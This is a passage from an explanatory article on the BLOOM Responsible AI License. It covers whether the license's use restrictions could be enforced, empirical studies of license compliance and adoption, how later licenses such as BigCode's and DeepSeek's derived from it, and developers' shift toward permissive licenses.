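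Henderson and Lemley think that bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforced than bans on competition, because they usually concern something other than copying. One of their examples is a ban on unauthorized professional advice, which a court could see as protecting public safety. That view would help BigScience against the clinic. But if other courts adopt the California judge's reasoning, these bans could fail too. Henderson and Lemley also suggest that blanket bans on AI for medical diagnosis may do harm if they become widespread, and a clinic with an accurate chatbot would surely make that argument.

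Vague bans are easier to attack than specific ones. A dosage recommendation is plainly medical advice, so the clinic would gain little by disputing the meaning of item (l). It is less clear whether a reminder to see a doctor if a fever lasts three days counts as medical advice. Item (d) is vaguer still, since it forbids generating personal information that "can be used to harm" someone, and almost any home address fits that description. A court could strike down item (d) alone, because paragraph 12 keeps the other provisions in force.

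The doctrine of copyright misuse probably would not protect the clinic either. It stops an owner from using a copyright to gain control that copyright law does not give and that public policy opposes. In the leading case, from 1990, the license barred a customer from competing for 99 years. In a later case, a maker of telephone equipment allowed its software to run only on its own hardware, and the court objected that the maker was gaining control over products in which it had no copyright. BigScience, by contrast, lets anyone compete with BLOOM. The misuse argument is strongest against BigScience's claim over models trained on BLOOM's output, because those models contain none of BLOOM's weights. Even there, BigScience gains no commercial advantage, unlike the companies that lost these cases. Misuse is also a defense only to a copyright claim, so the clinic would need it only if BigScience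 had a copyright.

### Who would pay to sue, and for what?

Contract damages normally make up for the claimant's loss. BigScience gives BLOOM away, so it loses no sale or royalty when the clinic misuses the model, and the patient suffers the harm. BigScience's best hope would be a court order telling the clinic to stop. Mitchell observes that lawyers want money, and a violator may have little to offer except a promise to stop.

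Henderson and Lemley don't think cost rules out enforcement, because the companies that might enforce such terms are among the largest in the world and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. Meta is one of those companies, but BigScience was a volunteer workshop. The BLOOM license also makes a lawsuit harder because it doesn't specify which country's law or courts apply, set a sum for each violation or require the loser to pay the winner's legal fees. Since the copyright grant is irrevocable, BigScience would also have to argue that the grant never covered medical advice.

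Defenders of these licenses can reply that most rules work without a lawsuit. Mitchell writes that a credible legal threat can deter people "surprisingly well", at least those who read the terms and whom a claimant could find. A company may obey a doubtful clause rather than pay to challenge it. Henderson and Lemley accept this, and cite research by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when courts would not enforce it. In the example, a cautious lawyer at the clinic who found item (l) would probably recommend another model.

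Licenses can also shape what a profession considers acceptable. Henderson and Lemley report that machine learning researchers tend to take such terms seriously, and that some have called it "stealing" to train a model on a competitor's output in breach of the competitor's terms. But they warn that this respect for terms can discourage honest safety research while doing nothing to stop a determined abuser. BigScience wrote in the license's preamble of "tangible steps" towards protecting the community from inappropriate uses, but it did not promise complete control.

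### How would anyone find out?

A company that keeps its weights private can watch its users and close their accounts. For example, when supporters of Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate, commissioned a chatbot to imitate him, OpenAI banned the developer's account for breaking its usage policies. BigScience cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs BLOOM on a private computer, even though it reserves the right to restrict misuse. US anti-hacking law would not help either, because BigScience gives every user the complete model. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer system do not break that law merely by using it in a way the owner forbids.

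Patients can at least see the clinic's chatbot, but they would still have to learn that it runs on BLOOM. The firm must keep BigScience's notices, though these could be in files on the clinic's server that patients never see. Item (e) requires a statement that a machine wrote the text but doesn't require naming the model. An employer who used BLOOM in-house to reject job applicants on discriminatory grounds would be much harder to catch, because the applicants might not know that any model was involved.

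The license gives BigScience no right to inspect a user's systems and does not require anyone to report a violation. Mitchell suggests that a stronger license could require developers to report suspected abuse and to enforce the bans against their own users. It could also let victims sue. These changes would help most where the firm is honest but is dealing with a dishonest clinic. They would do little about a person who downloads the model anonymously.

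### What happens in practice?

Available evidence suggests that the terms often disappear before they reach the final user. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected license information on 1.6 million models and looked for the more popular ones in software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study checked whether each project's code loads the model, to exclude projects that only mention it in a comment. It then compared the model's license with the licenses in the project's files.

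Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, they classed 128,568, or 35.5%, as violations of the model's license. In 84.9% of these violations, a project under a permissive license such as Apache 2.0 used a model under a license written for AI. Only 0.4% of links from such models led to a project with the same type of license. The share with a matching type was 25.3% for copyleft licenses such as the GNU General Public License, perhaps because programmers have had decades to get used to them.

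These figures are weak evidence of harmful use, because a project that drops the BLOOM license may still use the model harmlessly, for example to summarize football reports. They also do not separate RAILs from other AI licenses, and they depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Jewitt and colleagues expect an application to include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different license. The BLOOM license is arguably less strict about a program that downloads BLOOM from Hugging Face when it runs, because the programmer distributes no copy of the model. When the researchers applied the European Commission's license-compatibility rules, which do not account for AI-specific licenses, the violation rate fell to 3.2%. They also estimated that choosing a different license for the project would fix 86.4% of the conflicts they found, which suggests that most were more likely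 careless than deliberate.

Developers often leave out license terms even when they are easy to follow. Permissive licenses ask for little more than a copy of the license and a copyright notice, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of the permissively labeled models it examined lacked the full license text. If developers omit even this, a downstream user such as a clinic may well never see Attachment A, which lists BLOOM's use restrictions, and BigScience would then struggle to show that the user had agreed to them.

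There has been little enforcement of the restrictions. Henderson and Lemley consider Stable Diffusion, whose makers adapted the BLOOM license, a perfect test case. People used the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its license would prohibit, but as of 2025 the developers had not sued them. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that offered such images. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so the city did not need to be a party to any license.

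The closest a developer has come to enforcement was in 2023, when Meta sent takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. The notices concerned copying, not harmful use, and Meta gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested them. Developers may also have a selfish reason not to sue. Many train their models on text from websites whose terms forbid it, and a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them.

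Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures ban harmful uses directly. A health regulator could then act against the clinic whichever model it used, without proving who owns the weights or what the firm put in its contract. But a statute cannot replace every item in Attachment A. Item (f) forbids disparaging others, and in the United States the First Amendment protects much of that speech from a government ban. A private contract can sometimes restrict such speech if the speaker agreed to it.

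## What did later AI licenses take from it, and how widely did they spread?

Several later licenses reuse the text of the BLOOM license, including those for Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and DeepSeek's earlier models. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma licenses ban many of the same uses, but there is little evidence that either company worked from BigScience's list. By January 2024, almost a quarter of the licensed models on Hugging Face had a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The number of models with a RAIL has grown since then, but by May 2025 their share had roughly halved because the use of ordinary open source licenses grew much faster.

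### The first descendants

The BLOOM license applies only to BLOOM models and their derivatives, so other developers could not use it as written for their own work. BigScience therefore wrote a general version, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, dated August 18, 2022. Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor called it "almost the same" as the original when they announced it. Most of the changes extend the wording from text to images and other content, but one narrows the ban on impersonating others to cases where they have not consented. An assistant who uses a model to write emails in a director's name, at the director's request, might violate the BLOOM license but not the general version.

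The license for Stable Diffusion, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), followed four days later. It comes from CompVis, the research group that helped develop the model. Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor wrote at the time that it was an adaptation of the BLOOM license, whereas the RAIL Initiative calls it an update of the general version. On either account its text derives from the BLOOM license, but the wording fits the second better. For example, it bans false "information and/or content", a phrase that appears in the general version but not in BLOOM's.

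CompVis kept all the bans except the two on labeling and impersonation. Dropping the impersonation ban is odd, because the general version gives deepfakes as its example of impersonation, and an image generator is much better at making them than BLOOM is. The remaining bans on harassment and illegal use still cover many deepfakes. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company's announcement of the model, thanks Hugging Face's legal and ethics teams. It says that users may use the model commercially but must include the license with every copy and make it available to the users of any service built on the model.

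BLOOM's license required users to try to run the latest version, a term that soon proved unpopular. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience meant this for emergencies, such as a fault that could cause serious harm, but some people feared having to pay for every update, even a worse one. OpenRAIL++-M, a variant of the Stable Diffusion license, left the requirement out in November 2022, and so did later licenses from BigCode and DeepSeek.

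### What BigCode changed

BigCode, an open research project on models that write code, revised the license most thoroughly, in two steps. The first was an interim version, the *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022), dated December 22. BigCode said in an accompanying FAQ, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, that the license's restrictions were "mainly inspired by BigScience's approach". It added a ban on malware but kept BigScience's bans on medical and justice uses word for word.

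The final version, which covers StarCoder, narrows many of the bans. The table compares the BLOOM license with the *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, as recorded in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licenses.

| Subject | BLOOM license | BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | No specific ban | Bans malware and other content for harming electronic systems |
| Personal information | Bans information that can be used to harm someone | Bans it only if the purpose is to harm others |
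| Machine-generated content | Requires a label in any context | Requires a label in any public context |
| Harassment and defamation | Bans both | Bans both if intentional |
| Impersonation | Bans it | Bans impersonating people in order to deceive |
| Discrimination | Bans uses with a discriminatory intent or effect | Bans uses with a discriminatory intent |
| Medicine | Bans medical advice and interpretation of results | Bans them only as a substitute for professional advice, diagnosis or treatment |
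| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | Bans generating information for these processes | Bans fully automated decisions in these processes |
| Passing on the bans | Requires the same restrictions | Allows similar restrictions that achieve the same purpose |

These changes fix several of the problems with Attachment A. A refugee charity could use StarCoder to help translate a statement for an asylum hearing, as long as the model did not decide the case. A doctor could draft an explanation of a test result with it and then check the draft. The birthday poem would need no label in a private card.

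The narrower bans also permit more harmful uses. A company that wrongly believes its screening tool is fair could violate the BLOOM license but not BigCode's discrimination bans, which require intent, and intent is hard to prove. BigCode's wording is better for a general-purpose model because it prohibits far fewer harmless uses, but it loses most of the protection against careless harm.

BigCode also tried to make the bans easier to enforce. The interim version keeps the use restrictions in force even if a court finds the copyright and patent section unenforceable. The final version describes itself as both a license and a contract, and makes compliance with Attachment A "a condition to the grants". That condition would strengthen a claim that a forbidden use infringes copyright, if copyright protects the weights. The final version also drops the word "irrevocable" from the copyright grant,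 but adds no right to terminate after a breach.

The final version of BigCode's license gives distributors more freedom. A company whose terms of service already ban harassment and malware may be able to keep its own wording instead of copying Attachment A. However, people could disagree over whether a paraphrase achieves the same purpose, and the bans could weaken each time someone rewrites them. Anyone who shares a modified model must document the changes at least as well as the original developers documented the original model, whereas the BLOOM license requires only a notice that files have changed.

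### Copied text and similar lists

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, clearly based its license on the Stable Diffusion license. In that earlier license, CompVis wrote that generative models could transform how "artists, among other individuals" benefit from AI. ScanCode LicenseDB's *DeepSeek License Agreement v1.0* (2023) has the same sentence without the mention of artists, and most of its other paragraphs match CompVis's almost word for word. It also omits the two bans that CompVis had dropped. DeepSeek's license therefore descends from BLOOM's, even though it doesn't mention BLOOM or BigScience.

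DeepSeek's Attachment A bans all military use, which BLOOM's does not, but omits BLOOM's medical and justice bans. It also forbids "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", which is at least as vague as anything in BLOOM's list. Unlike BigScience, DeepSeek specifies that Chinese law applies and that disputes go to the courts where its Hangzhou company is based.

The evidence for Llama and Gemma is much weaker. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) measured how many pairs of consecutive words licenses share, and found that most licenses had an overlap of at least 10% with at least one other. They quote the harassment clauses from the BigScience, Llama and Gemma terms as an example of similar restrictions. BigScience forbids people to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta forbids them to "engage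 in, promote, incite, or facilitate" harassment, abuse, threats or bullying. The quoted BigScience clause shares no pair of consecutive words with Meta's or Google's.

All three licenses address harassment, but companies have many reasons to ban it, and social networks and other online services had done so for years. Legal documents also share stock phrases, so licenses can overlap even when their drafters never saw each other's work. Meta could also have drawn on its own OPT-175B license, which came out shortly before BigScience's and which Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor say could count as a research-only RAIL. BigScience may have influenced Meta's later lists, but showing this would take drafts or testimony from the people who wrote them.

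An earlier comparison, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses restricted discrimination, disinformation and illegal use, and most addressed privacy. Only some restricted medical or military uses. Developers tended to add bans that suited their products. One roboticist, for example, wanted a ban on destroying property or injuring people, which text-model licenses had not needed.

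### How many models have such a license?

The main figures come from Hugging Face, where each model's files are kept in a repository. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 repositories with a license, and RAILs were the second most common type.

| Date | Repositories with a RAIL | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
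| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |

Apache 2.0 had a 38.1% share in January 2024, and the MIT License, another permissive open source license, had 17.5%. RAIL models ranked only fourth by downloads, however, behind those under Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses, so many repositories with a RAIL evidently had few users.

Stable Diffusion explains much of this pattern. Text-to-image models were the most common type under these licenses, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to its influence. If a hundred hobbyists each retrain Stable Diffusion to draw in a different style and upload the results, all of them must keep its restrictions, so the count rises by a hundred although only the original developers chose those restrictions. The 41,700 repositories are therefore good evidence that the license spread, but not that 41,700 developers preferred it to Apache 2.0.

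The number of RAIL models kept growing, but their share of licensed models fell. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. They classed the licenses of 12.1% of these models as RAILs and 61.5% as open source. That is about 78,000 RAIL models, nearly twice as many as in January 2024, while the number of licensed models almost quadrupled. RAILs covered fewer than 5% of all the models examined.

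The two studies define RAILs differently. The 2024 study counted the 3,566 Llama 2 repositories separately, while the 2025 study treats any license with use restrictions as a RAIL. Including Llama 2 brings the earlier figure to about 26%, so on a more comparable basis the share fell by slightly more than half.

Supporters of these licenses wrote both studies. Contractor and McDuff, who helped develop the BLOOM license, co-wrote both, and Muñoz Ferrandis and Jernite co-wrote the first. The figures come from Hugging Face's public data, so others can check them, but the interpretation is somewhat generous. The 2025 study describes "increasing adoption", which is true of the number of models but not of the share.

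*License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), an independent count by the software industry analysts RedMonk, found a similar pattern among about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Almost 70% had no license. More than two thirds of the rest had a license approved by the Open Source Initiative. OpenRAIL was the most popular family after Apache and MIT, which RedMonk found unsurprising given its ties to Hugging Face. Hugging Face coordinated BigScience and also runs the site that all these studies counted, so the licenses may well be less common elsewhere.

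Large AI companies have made little use of the BLOOM license. A 2025 study in collaboration with the Open Source Initiative listed the licenses of 2,028 models from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and xAI. Only two, both from Microsoft, had the BLOOM license, while about 61% had Apache 2.0 or MIT. In a separate, larger sample, Alibaba's Qwen models were the most popular starting point for other models, and most of the Qwen models on Alibaba's own list were under Apache 2.0. This probably helps explain why the RAIL share fell. People who retrain an Apache-licensed model have no use restrictions to pass on, so retraining, which once spread Stable Diffusion's license, now favors open source licenses.

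### Attempts at a standard

As more developers edited Attachment A, users had more versions to compare. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers for the 2024 study. One said it was hard for people to know the difference between "license A and B", and another said licensing was "not our expertise". The researchers proposed "standardized customization", in which developers would choose from a common set of clauses instead of writing their own.

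They put this into practice with an online license generator, which opened in March 2024. A developer chooses what the license covers and whether it is for open, research-only or proprietary use, and can add up to 15 optional restrictions to the 10 mandatory ones. By May 2025, people had created 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests, and about half had customized the restrictions. Users included developers of models for autonomous driving, earth observation and medical analysis.

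That number is small compared with the tens of thousands of models that inherited a RAIL. The most popular choice was the research-only license, which departs from BigScience's approach by excluding businesses. Nearly half of the licenses restricted source code, which BigScience had deliberately left under Apache 2.0.

By August 2022, the RAIL initiative was working on a formal standard with IEEE, an engineering association, and by 2025 IEEE had published it as IEEE 2840. McDuff and colleagues hoped it would make the wording of licenses more consistent and their spread easier to track. A standard could reduce confusion over what a license bans, but it would not help a licensor find out how people are using a model.

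According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, a French government center of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models with licenses that prohibit unethical use.

### Developers who changed course

Some developers have since dropped use restrictions. DeepSeek released its V2 and V3 models under its BLOOM-derived license but chose the MIT License for R1, its reasoning model. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* quoted the company's explanation as "clear open access". The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, first released Dolma, a dataset for training language models, under a license with use restrictions. It later switched Dolma to ODC-By, an open data license that requires attribution. McDuff and colleagues say this change allowed the institute to release its OLMo models, which it trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

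McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers are wary of clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court. Commercial motives may matter too, since a company that wants others to build on its model has good reason to choose a license their lawyers already know. The RAIL Initiative itself warned that moving a widely used model from an open source license to an OpenRAIL might drive some users away. Microsoft released the weights of its Phi models under an open source license and put its advice on high-risk uses in the documentation instead.

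Other companies kept restrictions but added terms that protect their business. The study with the Open Source Initiative, presented in October 2025, quotes several of these licenses:

- Meta's Llama 3 license includes a policy on acceptable use, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users also need Meta's permission. For Llama 4, Meta withholds the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union.
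- Alibaba's license for some Qwen models requires commercial users to request a separate license if they have more than 100 million monthly users.
- xAI's license for Grok 2 bans using the model or its output to train other general-purpose models, apart from permitted versions of Grok 2 itself.
- Google's Gemma terms incorporate a separate policy on prohibited uses.

The user limits, the ban on training rival models and Meta's exclusion of Europeans have no counterpart in the BLOOM license.

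Chinese developers' licensing choices now matter more than they did in 2022. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, were open-weight or had been announced as such in its rankings. Seven of those eight came from China. Some open-weight models have licenses that look more permissive than they are. RedMonk found that certain Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and some Mistral models use a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it neither the MIT License nor open source.
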